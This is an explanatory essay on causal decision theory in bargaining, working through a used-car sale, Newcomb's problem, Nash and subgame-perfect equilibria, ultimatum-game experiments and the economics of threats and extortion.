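# Causal decision theory in bargaining: threats, commitments and the claim that it defers to the other party

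## Causal decision theory and the elements of a bargain

Causal decision theory (CDT) says that a rational agent picks the act with the best expected effects and takes as given whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from its main rival, evidential decision theory. Its critics think it does badly in bargaining. They argue that once the other party has made a demand and will not move, giving in has better effects than holding out, so an agent who follows CDT gives in. On their account, everyone who knows this learns to demand nearly everything.

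### One car, one seller, one buyer

Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher and one of CDT's best-known critics, gives this example in his reference page *Ultimatum Game*. Only one person in town is selling a used car, and only one person wants to buy it. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The sale creates $3,000 of value, which economists call the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At $6,500, each side gains $1,500. At $5,300, the seller gains $300 and the buyer gains $2,700.

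If they cannot agree, she keeps her car, he keeps his money, and they create no surplus. The disagreement point is what each party gets in that case. Here both gain zero, but a second buyer offering $6,000 would raise the seller's disagreement point to a gain of $1,000, and she would then have no reason to accept $5,300.

An offer proposes terms that the other party can accept or refuse. A demand is an offer whose maker says he will settle for nothing less. A threat is a statement that its maker will do something the other party would dislike unless he gets what he wants, as when the buyer adds "or I walk away". If the seller held out for $6,500 and the buyer walked away, he would give up a gain of $1,500, so she may well doubt him. A threat is credible when the other party has reason to believe that its maker will carry it out.

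The buyer could remove the seller's doubt with a commitment, a step that takes away or penalises his own later options. Suppose he signs a contract to pay a third party $3,000 if he ever gives more than $5,300 for the car. Buying at $6,500 would then leave him $1,500 worse off than not buying at all. Making this option worse strengthens his bargaining position, provided the seller sees the contract before she names her price.

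### What the theory requires of the seller

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the standard formula for the value of an act:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) u(A, K)

A is the act. Each K is what the philosopher David Lewis, whose version of 1981 this is, called a dependency hypothesis: a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. P(K) is the probability that she gives to that statement, and u(A, K) is how good things would be for her if she did A and the statement were true. She multiplies the two, adds up over every K, and picks an act with the highest total. It helps to think of a K as a list of conditionals, one for each act: if I did this, that would result. (As Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, explains, Lewis's own conditionals give the chances of various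 results, since he doubted that there is always a fact about exactly what would have happened.)

Suppose the buyer has just said "$5,300 or I walk", and the seller can only accept or hold out for $6,500. She thinks he is either firm and would leave if she held out, or bluffing and would pay.

| | Buyer is firm | Buyer is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept $5,300 | $300 | $300 |
| Hold out for $6,500 | $0 | $1,500 |

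Let p be her probability that he is firm. Accepting is worth $300 whatever p is, and holding out is worth $1,500 × (1 − p), so accepting is better only when p is above 0.8. A seller who is 90% sure that he is firm compares $300 with $150 and sells, while one who is 60% sure compares $300 with $600 and holds out. Both are following CDT, because the formula has no term that favors giving way and the value of p has to come from outside it.

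The calculation uses the same P(K) for both acts, which is what the critics attack. Whether the buyer is firm is a fact about how he would respond to each thing the seller might do. His finances, his temper and any contract he has signed settled that fact before she spoke. Her answer selects an outcome within a column of the table but cannot change which column she is in.

The outcome still depends on the seller's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against overlooking this kind of dependence, using the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass the exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases. She mistakenly treats passing as a state whose probability is independent of her act, when studying raises that probability. The seller would make the same mistake if she took "the buyer ends up paying $6,500" as one of her hypotheses, because holding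 out may cause the buyer to pay that price. "The buyer would pay $6,500 if I held out" is a proper hypothesis, because it specifies how the payment depends on her act.

P(K) can change before she chooses. If the buyer shows her his penalty contract, p rises close to 1, and under CDT she uses the new figure. But she may not count her own refusal as evidence that he was bluffing all along.

The u in the formula also covers everything the agent cares about. If the seller hates being pressured into a low price, selling at $5,300 is worth less than $300 to her. If she sells a car every month and buyers talk to each other, the sum must include the effects of refusing today on next month's offers. The charge that CDT defers therefore applies most clearly to a single sale between people who care only about their own gain and will never meet again.

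### Newcomb's problem

Under the rival theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. Its formula replaces P(K) with P(K | A), the probability of K given that the agent does A. Newcomb's problem is the standard case that separates the two theories. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use a version with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it holds the million, so under EDT that choice has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so under CDT taking both boxes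 adds $1,000 whatever probability the agent gives to the million, and she should take both.

### Best responses and equilibrium

CDT is a theory for a single chooser, but the argument about bargaining uses terms from game theory, which deals with several choosers whose results depend on one another's choices.

A best response is the act that gives an agent the most, given what the other party does. In a variant of the car sale, the buyer and seller each secretly write down how much of the $3,000 surplus they want. If the two figures add up to $3,000 or less, each gets the amount they wrote. If they add up to more, there is no sale. If the buyer writes $2,700, the seller's best response is $300, because a higher figure would prevent the sale and a lower one would get the seller less money.

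A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. The equilibria of the envelope game include $2,700 for the buyer and $300 for the seller, $1,500 each, and $300 for the buyer and $2,700 for the seller. It would be odd to describe the unequal cases as one side deferring to the other, because when the buyer writes $2,700 and the seller writes $300, each is responding equally well to what the other wrote.

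Subgame perfection is stricter because it requires every player's plan to be a best response at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Suppose the seller now names a price, either $5,300 or $6,500, and the buyer then buys or walks away. If he plans to buy at $5,300 and walk away at $6,500, her best response is to ask for $5,300. His plan gives him the most he can get at that price, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But his plan includes a threat that he would not want to carry out, because at $6,500 he would gain $1,500 by buying and nothing by walking away. Subgame perfection therefore rules out his plan. His only subgame-perfect plan is to buy at either price, and the seller, who can work this out, asks for $6,500.

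Two agents who follow CDT need not reach an equilibrium. If an agent knows what the other party will do, and her own act has no influence on it, CDT requires the best response. If she does not know, she treats each possibility as a K and weighs it by its probability. Suppose the seller in the envelope game thinks it equally likely that the buyer has written $1,500 or $2,700. She expects $750 from writing $1,500 and $300 from writing $300, so she writes $1,500. Suppose also that the buyer is 90% sure that she will write $300, with $1,500 as the only other possibility. He expects $2,430 from writing $2,700 and $1,500 from writing $1,500, so he writes $2,700. The figures add up to $4,200, and there is no sale. Both have done what CDT requires, but their choices are not an equilibrium of the game.

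Equilibrium adds an assumption about beliefs, which the game theorist Robert Aumann made explicit in a reading that Joyce adopts. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins both coins if the sides match, and the other wins them if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, since the loser would always rather have shown the other side. In equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half. Aumann reads the one half in each player's strategy as the other player's degree of belief that this player will show heads, so neither has to choose at random.

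Subgame perfection requires stronger beliefs, since each player must expect the other to choose well at every later point. In the short game with two prices, CDT needs few extra assumptions to meet this requirement. A buyer who follows CDT will buy at $6,500, and a seller who follows it and knows this about him will ask for $6,500. In the envelope game, however, CDT is equally consistent with a great many divisions. A contributor to the forum discussion *Which decision theory should we use?* argues more generally that probably no decision theory for a single player would lead to equilibrium play in all games, even if everyone adopted it, because many games have several equilibria and something outside the game has to select one.

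### The claim that CDT defers

The simplest version of the claim is that an agent who follows CDT gives the other party what it demands, because she treats the demand as settled and conceding then has better effects than refusing. Yudkowsky makes this claim about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. He argues that a CDT agent accepts $1, since accepting makes her a dollar richer than refusing, and that a proposer who knows this offers $1. He regards the car sale as the same problem, since a buyer who credibly insists on $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of the surplus.

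Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* widens the charge by tracing the standard economic answers on bargaining and blackmail back to CDT. It also adds a case in which two players meet for many rounds. In each round, both earn $2 if they both cooperate and $1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets $3. One player makes it known that he will cooperate in two rounds out of three as long as the other always cooperates, but will never cooperate again if she once fails to. She earns $4 every three rounds if she goes along and $3 if she refuses, so a CDT agent goes along, and he earns $7.

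The arithmetic is right, but the result doesn't follow from CDT alone. The example also assumes, independently of CDT, that one player has a fixed and publicly known policy and that the other can only respond to it.

The complaint is not specific to CDT. Yudkowsky himself holds that an EDT agent also takes the $1, because once she has seen the offer, refusing it is no longer evidence that the proposer offers more. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applies the claim to all "consequentialists", by which he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and so do not care whether their present options result from someone's earlier malice. In his view, such agents give in to credible threats unless the effects on their reputation are large enough to stop them, and they will just as readily threaten others who look likely to give in. That fits CDT, which has the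 proposer in the ultimatum game keep $9 for the same reason that it has the responder accept $1. A CDT agent therefore defers, if that is the right word, to whoever has already fixed their position, and is as willing as anyone to fix its own.

The claim that CDT defers to the other party has several versions, some much stronger than others. The most modest concerns a demand that is already fixed. The buyer has signed his penalty contract, the seller has read it, and p is close to 1. Accepting is worth $300 to her and holding out is worth almost nothing, so CDT recommends accepting. This follows from the formula if there is only one sale and the seller cares only about money. A defender of CDT has no reason to deny it, and can ask what the seller would gain by refusing.

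The claim that CDT agents concede in bargaining generally is much stronger. It requires the other party's position to be fixed, and known to be fixed, whenever a CDT agent chooses. This condition fails in the envelope game, where a CDT seller may write $1,500, or $2,700 if she thinks the buyer is timid. If the buyer only states a demand, she holds out for $6,500 when she thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the buyer won't stick to it.

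The criticism gets its force from the claim that CDT agents end up with little because others can foresee that they will concede. Here the seller is harmed before she has chosen anything, because the buyer signs his contract in the expectation that she will give way to it. If he faced a seller who he believed was certain to refuse anything under $6,500, the contract would only lose him the car, and if he cared only about his own gain he would leave it unsigned and pay $6,500. Such a seller would make five times as much as the CDT seller without ever having to turn down an offer.

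## The ultimatum game: why the theory accepts the smallest offer

The ultimatum game is a bargain with one offer and one answer. An experimenter gives two strangers $10 to divide. One of them, the proposer, names a split in whole dollars. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or refuses it, and if she refuses, both get nothing. They play once, and neither learns who the other is. Unlike the seller in the car sale, who had to guess whether the buyer meant what he said, the responder knows exactly what will follow from each answer.

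### The responder's choice

Suppose the proposer has offered $1. Accepting brings the responder $1, and refusing brings her nothing. She may be unsure about many other things, such as why the proposer chose this split or what he would have offered someone else. But every dependency hypothesis K to which she gives any probability includes the same two conditionals about her money, so her probabilities make no difference to the result:

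U(accept) = Σ_K P(K) × $1 = $1

U(refuse) = Σ_K P(K) × $0 = $0

CDT therefore recommends accepting, and the same calculation applies to any other positive offer. At $0 the two answers tie, and CDT permits both.

The responder may be convinced that the proposer would have offered $5 if he had expected her to refuse anything less, and she may even regret that he expected otherwise. Her calculation stays the same, because refusing now would not change what he expected when he made the offer.

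A proposer who knows that the responder will accept $1 or more gets $9 by offering $1 and $8 by offering $2, so he offers $1. This is the subgame-perfect outcome if she would reject $0. If she would accept $0, which leaves her with the same amount as rejecting it, he can keep all $10.

An EDT responder also accepts the $1, because the offer is no longer in doubt once she has seen it. Yudkowsky concludes that two EDT agents who know each other's reasoning will divide the money $9 to $1, as two CDT agents would. The two theories differ in Newcomb's problem because the agent chooses before she sees what is in the opaque box.

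### The argument in numbered steps

For this game, the argument that CDT defers to the other party runs as follows:

1. When the responder chooses, the proposer has already made his offer, and her answer cannot change it.
2. The rational answer is the one with the better expected effects.
3. The responder cares only about the money she takes from this game.
4. The proposer knows all this and knows that she will choose rationally.
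5. The proposer also chooses by expected effects and cares only about his own money.
6. Therefore he offers $1, and she accepts.

Economists usually reach this prediction without mentioning a decision theory. The economist Armin Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, list the assumptions behind it: the players know the rules, they look ahead, they care only about their material payoffs, and each knows this about the other. Arbital regards CDT as the source of the standard analysis. In the numbered version, CDT comes in at premise 2.

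Premise 1 fails if refusing can lead to a better deal. Falk gives an example with two rounds and 100 points to divide. If the responder refuses the first offer, she can make a counteroffer, but each point is then worth only a quarter as much. The original proposer would accept a single point in the second round, so she could keep 99, which are worth 24.75 first-round points. She therefore refuses anything below 25 in the first round, and the proposer offers 25. She is still a CDT agent who cares only about money, but she gets a quarter of the total because refusing a lower offer would leave her better off.

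Rejecting premise 2 means holding that something besides the effects of the answer counts towards its rationality. The responder might then refuse $1 even if every other premise holds. Anyone who calls this rational has to explain why she should take nothing when she could have had a dollar. Yudkowsky and Arbital try to explain this, rejecting premise 2 but accepting the other premises for the sake of the example.

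Premise 3 fails if the responder cares about how her share compares with the proposer's. Suppose each dollar he gets beyond her share is as bad for her as losing 50 cents. An offer of $2 puts her $6 behind, so accepting it is worth $2 − $3 = −$1 to her, while refusing leaves them equal and is worth $0. CDT now recommends refusing. An offer of $3 puts her $4 behind and is worth $1 to her, so she accepts it. A proposer who knows this offers $3, and both are following CDT.

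Without premise 4, the responder would still accept $1, but she might be offered more. A proposer who wrongly believes that she would reject anything less than half will offer her half. Without premise 5, a proposer might offer her half out of kindness. Her willingness to accept $1 therefore costs her money only if the proposer knows about it and wants to take advantage of it.

### A proposer who expects a refusal

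Premise 2 applies to the proposer as well, and it can cost him just as much. His hypotheses are about which offers the responder would accept, so his formula comes to

U(offer x) = (10 − x) × P(she would accept x)

Suppose the proposer is certain that the responder would refuse anything below $9. Every offer from $1 to $8 is then worth nothing to him, while offering $9 is worth $1, so under CDT he should offer $9. In Yudkowsky's version, the proposer simulates the responder, finds that she would predictably refuse any lower offer, and gives in. Yudkowsky remarks that under CDT and EDT, a proposer can do nothing with such an agent except give it almost all his money.

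The $9 offer and the responder's plan to refuse anything less form a Nash equilibrium. If she cares only about money, the plan is not subgame perfect, because she would do better to accept an offer of $8. But a CDT proposer needs only a probability that she will carry out the plan, whether or not it is subgame perfect.

That probability has to be high. Suppose he thinks there is a probability q that she refuses anything below $9, and that otherwise she accepts any positive offer. He expects $9 × (1 − q) from offering $1 and gets $1 from offering $9, so he offers $9 only if q is above 8/9. If q is instead the probability that she refuses anything below $5, he offers $5 once q is above 4/9. Each extra dollar she insists on raises the required probability by one ninth, so a responder who wants half the money can be much less convincing than one who wants nearly all of it.

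A CDT responder treats the proposer's offer as fixed because he has already made it. If the proposer also follows CDT, he treats her plan for answering offers as fixed, including her answers to offers he may never make. The usual prediction of a $9 to $1 split assumes that he can predict her response and that she has no plan to reject low offers.

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a forum post, makes the critics' complaint by comparing winnings. With $100 to divide, the economist's ideal agent accepts one cent, while a real person who refuses anything less than half gets $50 every time. The post concludes that the ideal agent's strategy must be a mistake. A commenter objects that "every time" doesn't apply, because people play the game once with a stranger. He asks whether anyone would still turn down the cent if players used accounts whose nicknames changed after each game. Another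 commenter replies that if people accepted such offers, everyone would receive them.

The reply is true of people in general, but it doesn't give an anonymous individual a reason to refuse. If proposers expect refusals because most responders refuse, a responder who secretly accepts everything gets the same good offers as the others. When a bad offer arrives, she accepts it, while those who refuse get nothing. Refusing benefits a particular responder only if proposers can tell her apart from the rest and adjust their offers accordingly. A further comment on the post gives the example of a machine that always offers 5%. Someone facing it would want to accept, even under the theories that the critics prefer.

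### Do responders care only about money?

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first laboratory version, in which players divided 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's summary, all 21 first-time proposers offered more than one mark, seven offered exactly half, and the average offer was 37%. When they played again a week later, the average fell to 32%, only two offered half, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. Experience moved the proposers only slightly toward the theoretical prediction.

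Later experiments found larger offers. Falk pools 875 offers from nine samples collected in seven countries. In 71% of them, the proposer offered between 40% and 50% of the money, and in fewer than 4% he offered less than a fifth. Proposers could make such offers out of kindness, fear of refusal, or both. In a dictator game, the other person cannot refuse, so fear of refusal plays no part. Falk reports that when Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games with real money, the most common offer in the dictator game was zero, although a smaller group still gave about half. Some proposers are evidently generous, but many make large offers in the ultimatum game because the responder can refuse.

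Responders' behavior bears more directly on premise 3. Some of the clearest evidence comes from games with a second round, in which a responder who refuses can make a counteroffer. Ochs and Roth studied 760 such bargains. In Falk's summary, responders refused 16% of the first offers, and in 81% of those cases they then asked for less money than they had just turned down. Someone who cared only about money might refuse an offer in the hope of getting more, but would have no reason to refuse it and then ask for less.

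Responders have also refused larger sums, which is evidence against the explanation that the stakes were too small to matter. When Hoffman, McCabe and Smith raised the amount from $10 to $100, proposers offered the same proportion, and some responders turned down as much as $30. Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with up to $100, when annual output per person there was about $670. Offers moved closer to half as the stakes rose. Falk says that refusals in her experiment did not depend on the stakes, whereas *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015) cites her for the finding that people refuse small sums more often than large ones. On either account, the responders who refused gave up real money, so premise 3 is false of them.

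The theory may describe responders better elsewhere. Falk also tabulates games that Henrich and colleagues ran in small-scale societies. Responders accepted all 70 offers among the Tsimané of Bolivia and 20 out of 21 among the Machiguenga of Peru. Yet Tsimané proposers offered 37% of the stake on average, and Machiguenga proposers offered 26%. If these proposers knew how readily responders would accept, premise 5 was false of them. If they did not know, premise 4 was false of them. The prediction of a minimal offer therefore failed even where responders behaved almost as the theory expects.

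CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, compares Kenyan farmers with American students. About 90% of each group accepted an offer of 40% of the money, and nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero. Only a refusal of a positive offer contradicts premise 3, because a responder who cares only about money gains nothing by accepting zero and so may refuse it. Fehr and Schmidt (2001), in *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity*, say there is overwhelming experimental evidence that not everyone is purely self-interested.

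### The acceptance rates on Yudkowsky's page

Yudkowsky gives acceptance rates that fall from 96% for an offer of $5 to 20% for an offer of $1, and attributes them only to "one paper". They exactly match the second study by Calvillo and Burgeno. In that study, 306 undergraduates at a Californian university each answered 20 offers from a $10 total, four at each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $5. The students read that the offers came from 20 earlier participants, and they all saw them in the same random order.

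De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues collected similar figures in *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (2011) from 403 psychology students in Belgium, who each responded to ten offers of a share of €10. The proposer's expected gain from each offer is its acceptance rate multiplied by the amount he would keep.

| Offer | Accepted in Calvillo and Burgeno | Proposer's expected gain | Accepted in De Neys and colleagues | Proposer's expected gain |
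|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | $4.80 | 98% | €4.90 |
| 4 | 79% | $4.74 | not used | – |
| 3 | 45% | $3.15 | 45% | €3.15 |
| 2 | 27% | $2.16 | 17% | €1.36 |
| 1 | 20% | $1.80 | 11% | €0.99 |

A CDT proposer who cared only about money and expected these responses would offer half. The large offers that people make are close to what CDT recommends, so they are not evidence against it as an account of proposers.

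The figures have limits. More than 80% of the Californian students were women, and the researchers paid only a randomly chosen subset according to their answers. Calvillo and Burgeno note that people refuse hypothetical offers more often than real ones, so the acceptance rates may be too low for games in which everyone is paid. The Belgian researchers also paid only ten of their 403 students from the game. Yudkowsky's statement that 85% of proposers offer at least $4 has no traceable source, and an earlier version of Yudkowsky's page has the note "find citation" beside it. The 85% figure is higher than the 71% in Falk's pooled data, though the latter leaves out offers above half.

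Calvillo and Burgeno tested whether people refuse low offers because they fail to think. They gave the students a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball. Students with higher scores accepted more offers, but the correlation was only 0.14, and the scores explained about 2% of the variation. The relationship did not depend on the size of the offer. Calvillo and Burgeno suggest that some low scorers may not have understood the game. De Neys and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.27 between test scores and accepting unequal splits, and none for equal splits.

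Careful thinkers do not behave like the money-maximizing responder either. In the Californian study, the high scorers on the test accepted $1, the lowest offer, only 26% of the time, according to approximate figures Yudkowsky read from a graph. Some refusals may be mistakes, but mistakes cannot explain all of them when even the high scorers refused so often.

### Fairness as part of the utilities

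The simplest defense of CDT against this evidence is that the experiments refute premise 3, not premise 2. Since u covers everything an agent cares about, CDT recommends refusing $1 of a shared $10 if the responder would rather get nothing than let the proposer keep $9.

It is harder to settle which preference to put into the utilities. A dislike of unequal outcomes, like that of the responder who lost 50 cents for each dollar she was behind, depends only on who gets how much. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether such a dislike is enough to explain refusals. They gave proposers different pairs of options, so that the same offer sometimes had a fairer alternative and sometimes did not. Responders refused the same offer at different rates depending on the alternative. As Yudkowsky reports the result, people are far more likely to accept $2 out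 of $10 if they know that the proposer could not have offered more.

A preference about final shares cannot produce this difference. When the offer is $2 for her and $8 for the proposer, the imagined responder values accepting at −$1 and refusing at $0, whatever other offers he could have made. Responders seem to care what the offer reveals about the proposer, and will give up money to punish someone who could have been fair and chose not to be. Economists call this negative reciprocity. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching guide, describes a design that separates it from dislike of inequality by adding two dictator games as controls.

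Falk and colleagues take their result as evidence against the practice in economics of defining an action's utility by its consequences alone, regardless of the alternatives. CDT does not require this, because u in the formula depends on both the act and K, and K may include the fact that the proposer passed over an equal split. Accepting $2 from someone who could have given $5 can therefore have a different utility from accepting $2 from someone who had nothing better to give.

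This reply succeeds, but if any refusal shows that the responder valued refusing, her behavior can never conflict with CDT, and the theory no longer predicts anything about her. A defender needs independent evidence of what she cares about, such as her choices in other games, and that evidence is not entirely favorable. Calvillo and Burgeno cite a study in which Yamagishi and colleagues found that refusing unfair offers was unrelated to how people behaved in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game or a dictator game. If refusals came from a general attachment to fair dealing, the people who refused should also have treated others more fairly in those games, so a specific dislike of being treated badly fits the result better.

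The reply also does not address the critics' original case. They can describe a responder who wants only money, perhaps because she has promised every dollar to a hospital. Under CDT, she should still accept $1, and a proposer who knows this will still offer it. Experiments on people with other concerns cannot show whether that advice is sound.

### Refusal as a policy that others anticipate

Yudkowsky instead explains the evidence by saying that people behave like agents who know that others are predicting them. A policy of refusing low offers leads proposers to make better ones, and a responder who sees a low offer keeps to the policy even though refusing now costs her money. He points out that the study with restricted options fits this account. If the proposer could not have offered more than $2, a policy of refusing $2 could not have brought a better offer, so the better policy is to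 accept.

He also finds that, given the acceptance rates, a proposer who offers $3 can expect about $3.15 and one who offers $2 can expect about $2.16, as though responders were giving back roughly what they had been offered. He compares this with a policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers.

The match holds for the group, but the spread of answers in Calvillo and Burgeno suggests that few individuals followed such a policy and that the group was mostly a mixture of people who take $1 and people who don't. Each student saw four offers of $1. If every student had accepted each offer with a 20% chance, the students' individual acceptance rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.20. The actual figure was 0.38, close to the maximum of 0.40 that would result if a fifth of the students accepted all four offers and the rest refused all four.

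The students also could not have known one another's reasoning in the way that two programs with published code might. In Yudkowsky's simplest cases, a policy of refusal benefits the player who adopts it because the players have this kind of knowledge. He concedes that the participants lack it, but suggests that they may have a good practical sense of what other people are like, or that evolution may have given them instincts that work like such a policy.

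If the policy is an instinct, it probably works through anger, which makes the account similar to negative reciprocity. Calvillo and Burgeno collected much of the considerable evidence that anger is involved. People refuse more unfair offers when they must answer quickly, when they have gone without sleep and when they are drunk, and they accept more after a ten-minute delay. But when Knoch and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a brain region involved in self-control, people accepted more unfair offers, which suggests that refusing can also take some restraint. We can't use either set of findings to decide between Yudkowsky and a defender of CDT, since an evolved policy and a taste for punishment could produce the same anger.

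The experiment with restricted options is evidence against a preference that concerns only the final shares. It does not decide between the unkindness account and the policy account either, because both predict that people will accept a low offer from someone who could not make a better one.

In another test, Bolton and Zwick compared the ordinary ultimatum game with the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps his share. Falk reports that in the last five rounds of the impunity game, every proposer made the offer that a person interested only in money would make. Hiding individual decisions from the experimenter, however, made little difference to offers in the ordinary game. Proposers there had apparently been making good offers because they feared losing money, not looking greedy.

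The impunity game cannot separate the three main explanations of refusal, because all of them predict that the responder will accept. Refusing would leave her further behind the proposer, would not punish him, and as a known policy would give him no reason to offer more. If people refused anyway, they would have to value refusing for its own sake, perhaps as a matter of self-respect. Keeping the refusal secret from the proposer would make the test stricter by ruling out refusal as a way of sending him a message. CDT could easily accommodate refusals under those conditions as a further preference, but they would be hard to explain as a policy for getting better offers.

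The best-shot game separates the accounts better. Two players contribute in turn to something that benefits both, and only the larger contribution counts. If the first player contributes nothing, the second does best by contributing four units, which leaves her with $0.42 and the first player with $3.70. If she also contributes nothing, both get nothing. Her position is much like that of an ultimatum-game responder who is offered a tenth of the money. Yet Falk reports that in experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, and later by Prasnikar and Roth, play converged on the subgame-perfect outcome, in which the first player contributes nothing and the second contributes four units. In the later experiment, both players could see how unequal the payoffs were.

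The simplest version of the policy account has trouble explaining this result. If the first player expected the second to contribute nothing, his best choice would be to contribute the four units, and she would get the $3.70. A known policy of refusing to contribute would earn her at least as much as a known policy of refusing $1 does in the ultimatum game, but people did not keep refusing. Falk suggests that intentions explain the difference. The first player has no equal division available to him, so contributing nothing is less of an insult than offering $1 out of $10. A defender of the policy account could answer that people refuse only to get a fair share, and that this game has no fair share to insist on. But the account then needs a standard of fairness in addition to the idea that others predict one's choices.

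A more direct test would vary what the proposer knows. Suppose he divides $10 believing he is playing a dictator game, and keeps $9. The experimenter then tells the responder that she may refuse. The proposer was free to be fair, so a responder who punishes unkindness has the usual reason to turn down the $1. But expecting a refusal could not have influenced his offer, so a responder who refuses only because proposers anticipate it has no reason to refuse here.

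## Threats: when the theory pays and when it refuses

In the ultimatum game, the responder's refusal ends the game, but when someone refuses to give in to a threat, the threatener still has to decide whether to carry it out.

Suppose a man walks into a shop and tells the owner he will throw his hammer through her window unless she gives him $10. A new window would cost her $100. The hammer is worth $5 to him, and he would not get it back. Assume that the police never come, that the two will not meet again, and that both care only about money.

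| What happens | Shop owner | Man with the hammer |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no threat | $0 | $0 |
| He threatens and she pays | −$10 | +$10 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he walks away | $0 | $0 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he throws | −$100 | −$5 |

### Threats, offers and warnings

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) points out that some threats only tell the other party about the speaker's incentives. Someone who says he will fight back if attacked, or match a competitor's price cut, would want to do so anyway when the time came. "Warning" is a clearer word for such a statement, and both sides benefit if it works.

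Schelling is more interested in statements in which the speaker announces something he has no incentive to do, either before or after the other party acts. The man with the hammer would lose $5 by throwing it and gain nothing, and his only reason for saying he will throw it is that saying so may get him $10. From here on, "threat" means only an announcement that its maker would rather not carry out.

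Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, illustrates the difference with Britain in the Second World War. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had calculated whether this was the right policy. But declaring war on Germany over Poland was a deliberate choice of policy, and a country may have to work to convince others that it would make such a choice.

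The other party can refuse an offer without ending up worse off. If the car seller turns down a price, she is where she would have been if the buyer had never called. The shop owner is worse off for the man's visit if she pays him, and much worse off if she refuses and he throws. One condition for a true threat in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a forum post, is that giving in is worse for the victim than the default, in which the extorter does nothing. The buyer who says "$5,300 or I walk" is a mixed case. He would rather pay $6,500 than leave, so he passes Schelling's test for a threat, but he can only withhold a gain from the seller.

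But once a threat is certain, the victim's position looks much like a trader's. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes the two sides as negotiating a price for not carrying out the threat. If the man is sure to throw the hammer unless he is paid, the disagreement point is a broken window and a lost hammer, where the owner loses $100 and the man loses $5. Any payment below $100 leaves both of them better off, just as a sale did for the two car traders. The man wants to move the disagreement point from zero to an outcome the owner would pay to avoid. Whether he has moved it depends on what he would do if she refused.

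### When the threat is empty

Suppose both follow CDT, each knows this about the other, and the man cannot bind himself. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then using it to work out the choice before it.

The man chooses last, after the owner has refused. He gets −$5 if he throws the hammer and $0 if he walks away, whatever else he believes. She has already refused to pay the $10, and throwing the hammer cannot change that, so he walks away. The owner can foresee this. Paying would cost her $10 and refusing would cost her nothing, so she refuses. The man can foresee her refusal, so he stays at home if the trip to the shop costs him a bus fare.

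A CDT agent therefore does not give in to an empty threat, meaning one that its maker would have no reason to carry out. The simplest version of the deferral claim overlooks this. The owner treats the man's demand as settled, since the man has already made it, but a CDT agent decides by the effects of refusing, and here refusing has no bad effects. Kokotajlo's version concerned only credible threats, so this objection does not apply to it.

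The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the owner plans to pay and the man plans to throw if she refuses. Subgame perfection rules it out, just as it ruled out the buyer's plan to walk away at $6,500.

The reasoning that protects the shop owner also works against CDT agents who want to make threats. A responder in the ultimatum game who says that she will refuse anything under $5 is making an empty threat if the proposer knows that she follows CDT and cares only about money. The proposer will offer her a dollar, and she will accept it.

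### How much doubt is enough

The owner refuses safely only if she is sure that the man would walk away. Let p be her probability that he would throw the hammer if she refused. Then

U(pay) = −10

U(refuse) = −100p

Paying is better when 100p is greater than 10, which means p is above 0.1. An owner who is 85% sure that the man is bluffing should pay him, because refusing would cost her $15 on average and paying costs $10.

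In general, the threshold for giving in is the demand divided by the harm. The car seller had to be more than 80% sure that the buyer was firm before she gave in, because giving in to a bluffer would have cost her $1,200 and standing up to a firm buyer only $300. The shop owner loses $10 by paying a bluffer and $90 by defying someone who means it, so she pays even if she is much less sure that the threat is real.

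The same calculation limits how much the man can get. At p = 0.2 she will pay any demand below $20 and refuse any demand above it. He can get nearly the full amount she stands to lose only if she is nearly certain that he would throw.

He could also threaten something worse, such as burning down the shop, which would cost her $100,000. She should then pay $10 if she thinks the chance that he would do it is above one in ten thousand. Schelling remarks that a threat is too large only when its size makes it hard to believe. In this calculation, a threat of ten times the harm is more effective as long as the victim thinks the man is more than a tenth as likely to carry it out.

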